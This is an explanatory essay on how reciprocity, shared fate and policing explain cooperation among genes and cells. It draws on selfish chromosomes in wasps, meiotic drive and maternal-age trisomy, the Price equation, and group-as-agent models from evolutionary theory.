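# Why genes and cells cooperate within organisms: reciprocity, shared fate and policing

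## Why the parts of an organism might not cooperate, and three explanations of why they do

The parts of an organism reproduce: cells copy their genes and divide, and the mitochondria that supply a cell with energy multiply inside it. Any of these parts could in principle leave more copies by working against the rest, and natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies. Yet most bodies hold together for a lifetime, and evolutionary biologists have three main explanations. *Reciprocity* is cooperation that lasts because each party's present behaviour depends on the other's past behaviour and both are likely to meet again. *Shared fate* means that parts can leave descendants only, or mainly, through the success of the same whole. *Policing*, also called enforcement, is a trait that evolved, at least in part, to reduce selfish behaviour by other members of a group.

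Some males of the jewel wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* carry an extra chromosome, PSR (for "paternal sex ratio"), which the wasp does not need and which works against the rest of the organism. In wasps, an unfertilized egg grows into a son with one set of chromosomes, and a fertilized egg grows into a daughter with two. When a sperm carrying PSR fertilizes an egg, PSR destroys all the other chromosomes that came in with the sperm. The egg is left with the mother's set plus PSR, and it grows into a son. Ferree, Cummings and colleagues (2026), in *A male-transmitted B chromosome undergoes strong meiotic drag in females*, report that this happens in over 99% of the eggs that such sperm fertilize. The father's ordinary genes helped to build these sperm but are almost never passed on through them.

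Ferree and colleagues also measured how often daughters would transmit PSR. They switched off the PSR gene responsible for the destruction, which let daughters carrying PSR develop. These females matched ordinary ones in body size, lifespan and egg production, but they passed PSR to only 22% of their offspring, because the chromosome tends to drift away from the others as the egg cell prepares to divide. A male passes PSR to practically all of his sperm, so PSR is transmitted far more often when it turns a daughter into a son. In some wild populations near the Great Salt Lake in Utah, PSR reaches a frequency of 11%.

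Biologists call such a stretch of DNA a *selfish genetic element* because it increases its own transmission without benefiting the organism, and often while harming it. PSR is an extreme case, which is puzzling because every other chromosome in the wasp would also leave more copies if it could do the same.

### Routes to the next generation

What a part can gain by cheating depends on how it reaches the next generation, and the routes differ.

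A *gene* is the basic unit of inheritance, a stretch of DNA that in most cases specifies a protein. Humans have approximately 20,000 protein-coding genes, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute's *Talking Glossary of Genomic and Genetic Terms* (2022). Genes sit on *chromosomes*, long DNA molecules packed with protein. Human body cells have 23 pairs of chromosomes, one of each pair from the mother and one from the father, so a person has two versions, or *alleles*, of most genes. *Gametes* (eggs and sperm) have only one chromosome from each pair. They are made by a type of cell division called *meiosis*, which is fair when both chromosomes in a pair have the same chance of ending up in a working gamete. Under fair meiosis, an allele can increase its copies only by helping its carrier have more offspring. An allele that gets into more than half of the working gametes can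 increase its copies without helping its carrier.

*Organelles* are the specialized compartments of a cell. Two of them, mitochondria and the chloroplasts of plants, descend from free-living bacteria and still have some DNA of their own. Humans inherit mitochondrial DNA only from their mothers, so a son's mitochondria are not passed on to his children, however well they serve him. The genes in his cell nuclei can still be passed on through his sperm, so the two sets of genes benefit from different things even though they share the same cells.

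Cells have the sharpest division, between the *germline*, which can give rise to eggs and sperm, and the *soma*, which is all the other cells. A somatic mutation dies with the body, but a germline mutation can pass to children, and germline cells do compete. Neville, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sperm sequencing reveals extensive positive selection in the male germline*, sequenced 81 sperm samples from men aged 24 to 75. They identified 40 genes in which mutations help a sperm-producing stem cell outcompete its neighbours in the testis. Most of these genes are linked to developmental disorders or cancer risk in children. Among middle-aged and older men, 3–5% of sperm carried a disease-causing mutation of some kind, and the competition had raised the risk of known disease-causing mutations two- to threefold. *Mutation timing, accumulation, and selection in the male germline shape inheritance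 risk* (2026) counts only mutations already known to confer such an advantage, and reports them in about 0.35% of sperm at age 30 and 2.0% at age 60. So cell lineages inside a healthy man do gain at the expense of his children, though most of his sperm are unaffected.

### Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

The oldest general answer to the puzzle is kinship. *Relatedness*, written *r*, measures how much more likely members of a group are to share a gene than random members of the population. It is 1 for clones and 0 for strangers, and for full siblings in a species like ours it is ½. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection favours a costly act of help when

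*rb* > *c*

where *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient has and *c* is the number the helper gives up.

Suppose an animal gives up 2 offspring so that its full sister can raise 5 more. Then *rb* is ½ × 5 = 2.5, which exceeds 2, so the genes behind the helping spread. If the sister gains only 3, *rb* is 1.5 and selection acts against helping. Between clones, a gain of 3 would be enough, since 1 × 3 exceeds 2. Between strangers, *rb* is zero however large the gain, so kinship never favours the sacrifice.

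A body grows from one fertilized egg, so its cells are clones apart from new mutations. A skin cell that gives up its own line of descent to protect the germline is helping cells that carry the same genes, so Hamilton's rule reduces to *b* > *c*. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) reports that permanent multicellular life has arisen only in lineages whose daughter cells stay together after division, including animals, fungi and green plants. Where separate cells gather into a group, as in slime moulds, they have only ever been multicellular for part of their life cycle. This evidence is comparative, not experimental, but the pattern has held across many independent origins. The sperm stem cells also fit this explanation. A new mutation is the one gene that a cell does not share with its neighbours, so relatedness for that gene is below 1.

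### Fraternal and egalitarian alliances

Cells joining into bodies is one of a few events that biologists, following John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, call *major evolutionary transitions*. In each, units that once reproduced independently came to reproduce only as part of something larger. In other transitions, genes joined into genomes, two kinds of microbe merged into the complex cell with its nucleus and mitochondria, and some insects formed colonies with sterile workers. West and colleagues consider a transition complete when the parts can no longer replicate alone and so little conflict remains that the whole can be treated as a single individual.

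In 1997 the biologist David Queller divided these unions into *fraternal* and *egalitarian* alliances, and he compares their properties in *Liberté, egalité, fraternité*. Fraternal alliances join relatives of the same kind, such as the cells of a body. The members are interchangeable, the early advantage comes from numbers, and some members can give up reproducing because their relatives do it for them. Egalitarian alliances join unlike or unrelated parts, such as different genes in a genome or mitochondria and the nucleus. The early advantage comes from each partner doing something the other cannot, and neither can give up reproducing. A single cell can contain both kinds of alliance, since its many mitochondria form a fraternal alliance with one another and an egalitarian one with the nucleus.

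Hamilton's rule cannot account for cooperation in egalitarian unions. If a mitochondrial gene slows its own copying to the benefit of the nucleus, *r* between the partners is zero because the nucleus holds no copy of that gene, so *rb* is also zero. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019), in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, call kin selection "powerless" in such unions.

Relatedness among the symbionts sharing a host still matters, however. If they are all clones, a symbiont that helps the host also benefits copies of its own genes in the others, whereas in a mixture its rivals benefit too. In the models of *Transmission, relatedness, and the evolution of cooperative symbionts* (2019), this relatedness was a major determinant of how much symbionts cooperated with their host. But it has this effect only if the symbionts do better when their host does, and something other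 than kinship between host and symbiont has to make that happen.

Bourke (2023) points out in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* that each transition can create a new conflict. Genomes could be exploited by *transposable elements*, DNA sequences that copy or move themselves to new places in the genome. Sex allowed some chromosomes to bias meiosis in their own favor. The complex cell brought conflict between organelles and the nucleus, and growth in body size brought the risk of cancer.

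### Telling reciprocity, shared fate and policing apart

All three explanations predict that the parts will mostly cooperate, so observing cooperation does not distinguish between them. Researchers can tell them apart by interfering with the parts or by finding cases where such interference has occurred naturally.

| | What has to be present | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Repeated meetings, memory or recognition of the partner, and a response to its past conduct | Change one party's conduct, and the other treats it differently at later meetings |
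| Shared fate | A common exit to the next generation | Open a separate exit for one part, and selfish variants spread through it |
| Policing | A mechanism that removes the gain from cheating | Disable the mechanism, and cheating pays again |

Reciprocity is the most demanding of the three explanations, but animals can meet its requirements. Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger client fish at fixed stations, and Ågren and colleagues note that a client is less likely to return to a station where the cleaner has bitten it. The client has to recognize the station, remember the bite and act on it. Whether anything inside a cell can do the equivalent is a separate question, as is when tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move) benefits those who use it.

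Shared fate requires no detection of cheating and no response to it, because a part that damages the whole also reduces its own chance of being passed on. In support of this, West and colleagues report that when bacterial lineages changed from parasites into helpful partners, they tended to lose the ability to spread between unrelated hosts. Shared fate is weaker among the genes of a sexual organism, because sexual reproduction puts them into new combinations every generation. This allows a transposable element to spread through a population while harming each host it enters, and such elements make up around half of the human genome.

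Policing changes the payoff from competing. Frank (2003) explains in *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation* that when members of a group have little opportunity to compete with one another, they can raise their own success only by making the group more productive. Social bees offer a comparison. Honeybee workers control which larvae become queens by feeding them differently. In *Melipona* stingless bees, all larvae get the same food, so each larva's own development determines whether it becomes a queen. Queller reports that in one of these species 15.8% of females become queens. The colony needs almost none of them, and workers behead nearly all of them within a day. Less control over larvae thus goes with a surplus of queens, but the two groups of bees also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

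Reciprocity and policing overlap, and authors separate them differently. Ågren and colleagues count tit-for-tat as a form of enforcement, which is reasonable because retaliation also reduces the gain from cheating. But reciprocity depends on a particular partner's past behavior, while much policing does not. For example, when offspring inherit mitochondria only from the mother, the father's mitochondria are excluded whether or not they ever behaved selfishly, and no later meeting is needed.

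The explanations can also work together, as they do in worker bees. Bees determine sex as wasps do, so a worker can lay unfertilized eggs that become males. If the queen has mated once, a worker's relatedness is ⅜ to her sisters' sons and ¼ to the queen's sons, so she gains by letting her sisters lay. If the queen has mated many times, most sisters are half-sisters, relatedness to their sons falls to ⅛, and the worker gains by eating their eggs. Honeybee queens mate with many males, and honeybee workers do eat their sisters' eggs. Queller presents results from Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks that separate the effects of kinship and policing. In colonies with a queen, where policing operates, more workers reproduced when they were more closely related. When the experimenters removed the queens, and the policing with them, fewer workers reproduced when they were more closely related. Kinship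 was therefore restraining workers in the intact colonies too, but policing masked its effect.

Shared fate can similarly help policing evolve. In one of Ågren and colleagues' models, genes in the same cell have too little common interest to cooperate much, but enough for selection to favour genes that restrain the others. Policing can also work when the partners do not pass to the next generation together. The bobtail squid takes up its light-producing bacteria afresh each generation, so the bacteria do not depend on the squid's offspring, yet the squid still suppresses nearly all selfish behaviour among them.

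Researchers disagree about how much policing contributes to cooperation. Ågren and colleagues find it at every level of life and call it central. West and colleagues assign it a limited role in the origin of bodies and insect colonies, because clonal or monogamous groups had little competition to suppress and because additional policing tends to bring smaller benefits. Bourke's position seems the most defensible. The first multicellular clusters were small clones with few cell divisions and hence few mutations, so they began without conflict. They could do so only because their ancestors had already brought selfish genes and organelles under control, and larger bodies later needed controls of their own. If so, much of the disagreement is about when policing mattered.

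None of the three explanations relies on an outside enforcer, and a genome has nothing like the judge who can settle a contract dispute. A gene that silences a selfish element is itself a gene, so it spreads only if silencing leaves it more copies than it would otherwise have. This matters to the designers of gene drives, artificial selfish elements meant to spread useful traits through mosquito populations, because suppressor genes arise easily against a drive that harms its carriers. Ågren and colleagues think the most promising drives are those that suppressors cannot easily evolve to block, or that harm the insect less than suppressing them would.

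## Chromosomes as players in a repeated game

In 1981 William Hamilton and the political scientist Robert Axelrod suggested that reciprocity leads the two chromosomes of a pair to share the eggs fairly, because each could retaliate against the other in later eggs. A breakdown of this restraint towards the end of a mother's fertile life might also explain why Down's syndrome becomes more common with the mother's age.

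### The Prisoner's Dilemma and tit-for-tat

Their argument starts from a game called the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each either cooperate or defect, and in the evolutionary version the payoffs are in survival and offspring. If both cooperate, each gets *R*. If only one defects, the defector gets *T* and the cooperator gets *S*. If both defect, each gets *P*. The game requires

*T* > *R* > *P* > *S*

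Axelrod and Hamilton used *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0, but two defectors get less (1 each) than two cooperators (3 each). The definition also requires *R* to exceed the average of *S* and *T* (here 3 against 2.5), so that steady cooperation beats taking turns exploiting each other.

If the players meet only once, selection favours defection. Suppose instead that after each round there is a chance *w* that the same two meet again. A payoff one round ahead is then weighted by *w*, a payoff two rounds ahead by *w*², and so on. Two players using tit-for-tat cooperate in every round, so each gets an expected total of *R* + *wR* + *w*²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − *w*).

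Only two rivals need checking. Tit-for-tat reacts only to its partner's last move, so the best reply to it is the same each time a situation recurs. A best reply that starts by cooperating therefore cooperates for ever, and does no better than tit-for-tat itself. One that starts by defecting either keeps defecting, for a total of *T* + *wP*/(1 − *w*), or alternates between defecting and cooperating, for a total of (*T* + *wS*)/(1 − *w*²). Tit-for-tat does at least as well as both rivals when

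*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) and *w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*)

With the numbers above, the first threshold is 2/4 and the second is 2/3, so *w* must be at least 2/3. At that value a pair meets three times on average.

| Chance *w* of meeting again | Tit-for-tat against itself | Constant defection against tit-for-tat | Alternation against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 6 | 6 | 6.7 |
| 2/3 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
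| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 26.3 |

Constant defection is also stable at any value of *w*, so cooperation needs some way to get started. It can start through kinship or through a small cluster of tit-for-tat players who meet each other more often than they would by chance. If *w* is 0.9, a tit-for-tat player scores 30 against another tit-for-tat player and 9 against a constant defector, while defectors score 10 against each other. The cluster therefore does better than the defectors once about 5% of its members' meetings are with one another.

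### From tit-for-tat to Down's syndrome

The game doesn't require a brain. Axelrod and Hamilton pointed out that bacteria inherit their responses to the chemicals around them, and that these responses affect their neighbours' survival. But reciprocity does require that a defector cannot escape retaliation. Animals manage this by recognizing individuals. An organism that cannot do so can stay with a single partner, as a hermit crab does with its sea anemone. The chromosomes of a pair are in a similar position, since the same two sit together in every cell of the mother.

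1. When an egg cell goes through the first division of meiosis, it divides unequally. One product goes on to become the egg, and the other is a tiny cell called the *polar body*, which leaves no descendants. The making of sperm usually has no such dead end.
2. A chromosome "defects" if it gets into the egg more than half the time.
3. One defection triggers similar attempts by the partner chromosome in later eggs.
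4. When both chromosomes get into the same egg, the sperm adds a third copy. This is *trisomy*, and Down's syndrome is trisomy of chromosome 21.
5. While the mother has many eggs ahead of her, the threat of retaliation outweighs the gain from defecting. As her fertility ends, *w* falls below the threshold, defection pays, and trisomies become more common.

Axelrod and Hamilton argued that *P* > *S* holds here, because people with an extra chromosome have very few children on average, but a chromosome in the polar body is never passed on. They called it "pure speculation" that chromosomes could promote themselves during meiosis and that a defection in one developing egg could be detected in the eggs still waiting. Their only support was that a bacterium, with its single chromosome, is capable of complex conditional behaviour.

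Biologists have since confirmed the first link. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* describes such self-promotion, known as *meiotic drive*, as more common and widespread than biologists once thought. There is no comparable evidence for the second link.

Drive also fits the game, at least when the game has a single round. Traulsen (2012), in *From genes to games*, shows that drive can be modeled exactly as either a Prisoner's Dilemma or the related snowdrift game, also called "chicken", in which mutual defection is the worst outcome. *Games in tetrads* shows that, with two competing alleles, the fair allele disappears in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the snowdrift game it can spread whenever the driving allele is common.

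The repeated game suits chromosomes less well. Suppose drive does the mother no harm. Only one chromosome of the pair can enter the egg, so one's gain equals the other's loss. Fair meiosis gives each a chance of 0.5, and a defector that raises its chance to 0.8 leaves its partner 0.2. Then *T* − *R* and *R* − *S* are both 0.3, and the second threshold for *w* becomes 1. Tit-for-tat could resist a chromosome that alternates between defecting and cooperating only if the pair were certain to keep meeting forever. Retaliation can keep meiosis fair only if drive also does damage, for instance by spoiling some of the eggs.

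Axelrod and Hamilton applied the same end-of-game reasoning to microbes. A symbiont that passes both from parent to offspring and between unrelated hosts should turn from helpful to harmful when its host is badly injured, old or dying of something else, because the partnership has little future. They cited gut bacteria that contribute to sepsis once the gut is perforated, and the fungus *Candida albicans*, which lives harmlessly on the skin but can invade the body when the person is sick or elderly. They extended the idea to any cancers caused by viruses latent in the genome, since cancers tend to appear at ages when the virus's chance of passing to the host's offspring is falling fast. They also noted evidence that malaria can trigger Burkitt's lymphoma, a cancer caused by a virus, and suggested that the virus then spreads quickly before the host dies.

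None of these cases requires retaliation. The microbe only has to respond to its host's condition as its own transmission becomes more or less dependent on the host's survival. These cases fit shared fate, and its weakening, better than reciprocity.

### Chromosome errors and the mother's age

Births with Down's syndrome rise steeply with the mother's age. *Reduced quality and accelerated follicle loss with female reproductive aging* gives rates of about 1 in 1,490 for mothers aged 20–24, 1 in 200 at 35, 1 in 60 at 40 and 1 in 11 at 49. But the number of births depends on how often errors occur and how many affected embryos survive.

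Kloss and Nesse (1992), in *Trisomy*, reviewed studies of whether the extra chromosome 21 came from the mother or the father, and concluded that conceptions with trisomy 21 do not rise significantly with the mother's age. They argued that only survival changes, because older mothers' bodies reject fewer trisomic embryos, which may be adaptive for a woman with few chances left to have a child. A mother's age cannot cause errors in sperm, so if relaxed rejection were the only cause, trisomies of paternal origin should rise with her age as steeply as those of maternal origin. Paternal cases are rare, however. *The meiotic stage of nondisjunction in trisomy 21 (1992)* traced the extra chromosome in 200 families and found 188 maternal cases and only 9 paternal ones.

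Later researchers counted errors in eggs, before any embryo exists to reject. Thomas, Cavazza and Schuh (2021), in *Aneuploidy in human eggs*, estimated that roughly 10–25% of eggs have a wrong number of chromosomes (*aneuploidy*) in women in their early 30s, and more than 50% in women over 40. Stern, Biron and Moses (2016), in *Transmission of trisomy decreases with maternal age in mouse models*, examined rejection separately by studying trisomic mothers, who produce trisomic embryos at about the same rate at every age. Any change with age must therefore come from what happens to the embryos later. Transmission of the extra chromosome fell as the mothers aged, both in mice and in women with Down's syndrome, whereas Kloss and Nesse's idea predicts a rise. Axelrod and Hamilton were therefore right that errors increase with age, which is the fact they set out to explain.

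The full age curve fits their explanation much less well. *The Meiotic Spindle, Mechanisms of Chromosome Segregation and Aneuploidy* describes a study by Gruhn and colleagues of eggs from females aged 9 to 43, in which the error rate followed a U shape. According to *Genome diversity and instability in human germ cells and preimplantation embryos*, errors are frequent before age 20, least frequent between 20 and 32 (when they still affect about 20% of eggs), and become more frequent again from the mid-30s. In a repeated game, a teenager's chromosomes have the longest future together, so her eggs should have the fewest errors.

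The type of error doesn't match the prediction either. If both chromosomes of a pair forced their way into the egg, the egg would contain two whole chromosomes that had failed to separate in the first division. Gruhn and colleagues found this error most often in the youngest females, and it became rarer with age. *Origins and mechanisms leading to aneuploidy in human eggs* lists two other patterns. In premature separation, the two copies of a duplicated chromosome come apart one division too early. In reverse segregation, the copies separate in the first division and the paired chromosomes separate in the second.

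Errors in older eggs also have a mechanical cause. A protein complex called cohesin holds the two copies of a duplicated chromosome together, and it gradually disappears from the chromosomes of ageing mouse eggs. *Meiosis and maternal aging* identifies the early loss of this hold as a major source of errors in older women. Nagaoka, Hassold and Hunt conclude that no single factor explains the age effect. Gradual loss of cohesin would produce the rise in errors after 35 even without competition between chromosomes.

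### A known last round

The theory also has a problem unrelated to the data. Day and Taylor (1998) found in *Chromosomal Drive and the Evolution of Meiotic Nondisjunction and Trisomy in Humans* that the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma does not model the hypothesis adequately. Hurst (2022) explains in *Selfish centromeres and the wastefulness of human reproduction* that this is because menopause gives the game a fixed end, which makes defecting every time the stable strategy.

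In a game of exactly ten rounds with the payoffs above, two tit-for-tat players get 30 each. A variant that plays tit-for-tat but defects in round ten gets 27 + 5 = 32 against tit-for-tat, because its partner has no later round in which to retaliate, so the variant spreads. Once it is common, its members get 28 each against one another, and a new variant that defects in rounds nine and ten gets 24 + 5 + 1 = 30 against them. The same reasoning applies to round eight and every earlier round. Axelrod and Hamilton knew this result and avoided it by assuming that the number of rounds is not fixed in advance. The age at which a woman releases her last fertile egg varies, but it has an upper limit, and that is enough for defection to start spreading back from the last round.

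If chromosomes defect at every age, the game no longer predicts that trisomy rises with the mother's age, which the hypothesis was meant to explain. Day and Taylor therefore built a different model, which works only if drive is linked to the decline in the mother's remaining reproductive potential. In Hurst's account of it, stronger drive produces more trisomy as a by-product and also makes the mother more likely to die. A chromosome that drives strongly in a young mother therefore endangers many future eggs that might have carried a copy of it, while in an older mother fewer such eggs are at risk. Trisomy then rises with age, and with suitable parameter values the predicted curve closely matches the observed one.

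The chromosomes' restraint in this model comes from shared fate, their common interest in the mother's survival, and it weakens as she ages. No chromosome retaliates against another. The model's fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Day and Taylor could choose the parameter values and because, as Hurst objects, the link between drive and the mother's death is an ad hoc assumption.

### Models without retaliation

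Zwick, Salstrom and Langley (1999), in *Genetic Variation in Rates of Nondisjunction*, also criticized Day and Taylor's model, according to Hurst, because it explains neither eggs that lose a chromosome nor inherited differences in error rates. They had measured such differences in fruit flies. Among X chromosomes taken from two wild populations, the frequency of *nondisjunction* (the failure of paired chromosomes to separate) ranged from 0.006 to 0.241. The test was designed to make errors more likely, so these are not the rates in the wild. Two natural variants of a gene called *nod*, whose product helps chromosomes to separate, were associated with higher rates, and both are fairly common in wild flies.

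Zwick and colleagues proposed a model in which chromosomes compete to enter the egg, and nondisjunction is a harmful side effect that limits this drive. A variant can persist because it drives, even though it also causes errors. The model could explain why nondisjunction rates are high on average in both flies and humans, and why they vary between individuals.

Hurst noticed a problem with all three proposals. Egg-making is lopsided in many animals, so if drive produced trisomy as a by-product, they should all have high error rates. Among vertebrates, only mammals do. The rate per chromosome per embryo is close to zero in zebrafish and the frog *Xenopus*, about 0.04% in chickens and zebra finches, and roughly 1% in most mammals. Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes, so nearly a quarter of early embryos have an error, even when the mother is young.

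Hurst's explanation depends on *reproductive compensation*, meaning that when an embryo dies early, the mother can put the resources it would have used into other offspring. In humans, a single baby weighs about 3,296 g at birth and a twin about 2,336 g, so a mother who loses one of two twin embryos early still produces about 70% of the combined birth weight of two surviving twins. Hurst estimates that the extra weight raises the survivor's fitness by about 10%. A fish that releases its eggs into open water has no such compensation when one of them dies.

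The cell's machinery pulls a chromosome to one side or the other by its *centromere*. Suppose a rare centromere causes a fatal chromosome error only when it is heading for the polar body. A mouse carrying one copy conceives ten pups. In five cases the centromere goes to the egg normally. In the other five the embryos die, but the centromere loses nothing because it would not have reached the egg anyway. An ordinary centromere would also have reached five pups out of ten, but these five face less competition for food. If each does 10% better, the centromere gains the equivalent of half a pup, while the mother goes from ten pups to the equivalent of 5.5. In humans, who usually carry one baby at a time, the gain comes from a sooner or better-provisioned next pregnancy, in which the centromere again has an even chance of reaching the egg.

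The centromere that causes the death dies with the embryo, but its copies in siblings benefit, so this is Hamilton's kin selection acting against the mother. The argument holds whether the embryo dies from an extra chromosome or a missing one, which answers Zwick and colleagues' objection about losses. *An egg-sabotaging mechanism drives non-Mendelian transmission in mice* makes the idea more plausible, since it reports drive that works by sabotaging eggs.

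Hurst calls the evidence suggestive but not definitive. Inbred mice have very low error rates, as the model predicts, because both centromeres of a pair are identical and neither can gain an advantage over the other. But a mismatch anywhere in the genome might also disturb meiosis, which would explain the low rates too. Fruit flies have error rates comparable to ours, though their compensation is probably much weaker, and Hurst admits that this is a quantitative problem for the model. He proposes breeding mice whose centromeres match while the rest of the genome differs, and the reverse. The first group should have few errors if selfish centromeres are responsible, but many if general mismatch is.

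### Which conditions of reciprocity chromosomes meet

Chromosomes meet the first condition, repeated dealings with the same partner, because copies of the same two centromeres face each other in egg after egg, so neither needs to recognize the other. The existence of drive shows that a centromere can gain by defecting, and when both defect the embryo usually dies. Centromeres even behave conditionally. Hurst describes mouse centromeres that detach from the side leading to the polar body and reattach on the egg side. However, they respond to a chemical difference between the two sides of the cell they are in, not to what happened in an earlier egg.

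Chromosomes have no open-ended series of encounters, and no one has found a way for them to remember past ones. Each pair separates once, after which one of the two is usually in the polar body. Retaliation would have to come from a copy in a different egg cell, and some signal would have to reach that cell. Breeding experiments could look for such a signal. If chromosomes do retaliate, then in a female mouse with one strongly driving centromere, the rival centromere should start reaching more eggs in later litters, but only if the driver had been favored in the earlier ones.

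## Models of shared fate and policing

Shared fate and policing, unlike reciprocity, do not require memory of past encounters. To model them, biologists work out whether a gene spreads by outcompeting its neighbours inside a group or by making the whole group do better than other groups. The group may be the cells of a body, the genes of a genome or the bees of a colony.

### Selection between groups and within them

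In 1972 the theorist George Price published an equation that separates these two effects. Take a population of constant size, divided into groups of equal size, and let *p* be the frequency of an allele. If differences in reproduction are the only thing that systematically changes *p*, its expected change over one generation is

Δ*p* = cov(*w*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ) + E[cov(*w*ᵢⱼ, *p*ᵢⱼ)]

*w*ᵢⱼ is the expected number of offspring of member *j* of group *i*, relative to the population average, and *p*ᵢⱼ is the frequency of the allele in that member. The group averages are *w*ᵢ and *p*ᵢ. A covariance (cov) is positive when two quantities tend to rise together, negative when one tends to fall as the other rises, and zero when either does not vary. The term cov(*w*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ) measures selection between groups, and E[cov(*w*ᵢⱼ, *p*ᵢⱼ)] measures selection within groups, averaged over all groups.

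Suppose half of a population cheats and cheating is inherited. Each member has on average 1.5 offspring, plus 1 if it cheats, minus twice the fraction of cheaters in its group. Half of the groups have one cheater among four members, and the other half have three. In a group with one cheater, the cheater has 2 offspring and each cooperator has 1, averaging 1.25. In a group with three, each cheater has 1 and the cooperator has none, averaging 0.75. Groups with fewer cheaters do better, but cheaters do better than cooperators within every group. The second effect is three times as strong, so cheaters increase from 50% to 62.5% of the population.

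The within-group term disappears if the members of each group are genetically identical, or if they differ genetically but all have the same expected number of offspring. Biologists call the latter *repression of competition*. The same example then gives these results:

| | Between groups | Within groups | Cheaters in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed groups, free competition | −0.0625 | +0.1875 | 62.5% |
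| Clonal groups | −0.25 | 0 | 25% |
| Mixed groups, competition fully repressed | −0.0625 | 0 | 43.75% |

Cheating declines in both of the lower rows. It declines faster among clones because each clonal group consists entirely of cheaters or has none, and these larger differences between groups strengthen selection between them. The cells of a body are nearly clonal, while fair meiosis and egg-eating by honeybee workers are examples of repression.

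### When a group can count as a single agent

In *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), Gardner and Grafen worked out when biologists are justified in treating a group as one agent that tries to leave as many offspring as possible. They defined the agent's problem as choosing, from a set of possible phenotypes (forms and behaviours), the one with the highest expected reproductive success. They then checked whether six links between this problem and changes in gene frequencies follow from Price's equation.

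| Link | Clonal groups | Full repression | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If all groups are optimal, no gene is expected to change in frequency | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2. If all groups are optimal, selection favours no rare new variant | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3. If all groups are equally short of optimal, no gene is expected to change in frequency | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4. If all groups are equally short of optimal, selection favours at least one possible new variant | Yes | No | No |
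| 5. If groups differ, each gene changes according to its covariance with group success | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6. If no gene is expected to change and no new variant can spread, all groups are optimal | Yes | No | No |

The six links that justify treating an individual organism as an agent also hold for clonal groups. If a group is not clonal and competition within it is not repressed, none of the six can be proved, because a gene can spread by harming the group.

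Link 4 fails under repression because of how variants are spread among groups. Suppose a group of four does better only if all four members carry a new variant. In a clonal group, all four carry it if the founder does. In mixed groups, a member with a rare variant will usually have three neighbours without it, so the better phenotype hardly ever appears and selection cannot favour it. The population can then remain in a stable but suboptimal state, so link 6 fails too.

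Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, doubt that this makes repression the weaker case. A single organism may also need several mutations at once to reach a better form, and Grafen's earlier proof for individuals assumes that some genetic variant can produce that form. If we allow the same assumption for groups, link 4 also holds under repression. Whether the assumption is less plausible for groups is an empirical question.

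Gardner and Grafen concede that no real species has exactly zero selection within groups. The theory of individual organisms has the same weakness, because it assumes fair meiosis, but biologists use it anyway because exceptions rarely matter much. Gardner and Grafen suggest treating groups the same way where internal selection is negligible, as in some insect colonies.

They also deny that policing is a *group adaptation*, meaning a trait that selection has shaped for the reproductive success of the group. They argue that such traits can evolve only after something has eliminated competition within the group, so policing is a cause of group adaptation and cannot result from it. When honeybee workers eat one another's eggs, for example, they favour their closer relatives, which is not necessarily best for the colony.

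The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson do count policing as a group adaptation. Clarke, in *Adaptation, multilevel selection and organismality*, traces the disagreement to their definitions. Sober and Wilson require only that selection between groups be stronger than selection within them, so a group can evolve policing while its members still compete. Clarke finds both positions consistent, and both make the same predictions about gene frequencies, but they put events in a different order. If Gardner and Grafen are right, policing must first spread through the advantage it gives to individuals and their relatives.

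### Identical fates and common fates

Whether clonality or repression is the better foundation for a group agent depends on what it means for no gene to be "expected to change". Okasha and Paternotte point out that the phrase can refer only to alleles present in the population, or can also include neutral mutations that might arise.

If possible mutations count, clonality is not enough. Members of a clone can differ in expected offspring, for example because some receive more help than others. A neutral mutation in the well-helped members would spread, so links 1 and 3 fail. If only existing alleles count, the problem is with repression instead. Suppose asexual individuals of types A and B live in groups of four, and the members of each group reproduce equally. There are as many AAAA groups as BBBB groups, and both do equally badly, while AABB groups do better. A and B gain equally from the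 AABB groups, so neither changes in frequency even though the groups differ in success, and link 5 fails.

Okasha and Paternotte do not choose between the two meanings. But they show that if possible mutations count and link 4 is granted, all the links hold exactly when members of the same group have equal expected reproduction.

Members of a group can still reproduce equally for reasons that have nothing to do with the group. A herd of deer may be fast only because each deer is, which is why the biologist George Williams distinguished a herd of fleet deer from a fleet herd of deer. Similarly, aphids in a clonal group that never interact may all do equally well because they have the same genes. In Okasha and Paternotte's terms, the aphids have identical fates but not a common fate. One test is to consider what would happen if some members had a different allele. If each member's success then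 depended only on its own allele, the members would not have a common fate.

The parts of a body can be nearly clonal without having a shared fate. Liver cells and sperm-producing stem cells are both nearly clonal, but only the stem cells can compete for a place in the next generation.

### Groups with sterile members

Gardner and Grafen's model treats the members of a group as interchangeable, which does not fit a honeybee colony or a body with a separate germline. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) extends the model to insect colonies in which one queen does all the reproducing. Workers leave no offspring, so there is no selection within the colony, whatever genes the workers carry. The expected change in an allele's frequency is then the covariance, across colonies, between colony success and the allele's frequency in the queen.

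All six links hold whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine what the colony does. But when workers' genes matter, the workers must be related to the queen. If unrelated workers carried an allele that made them better foragers, the colony would produce more offspring, but none of those offspring would inherit the allele, so it could not spread. Any relatedness above zero is enough for selection to act on workers' genes.

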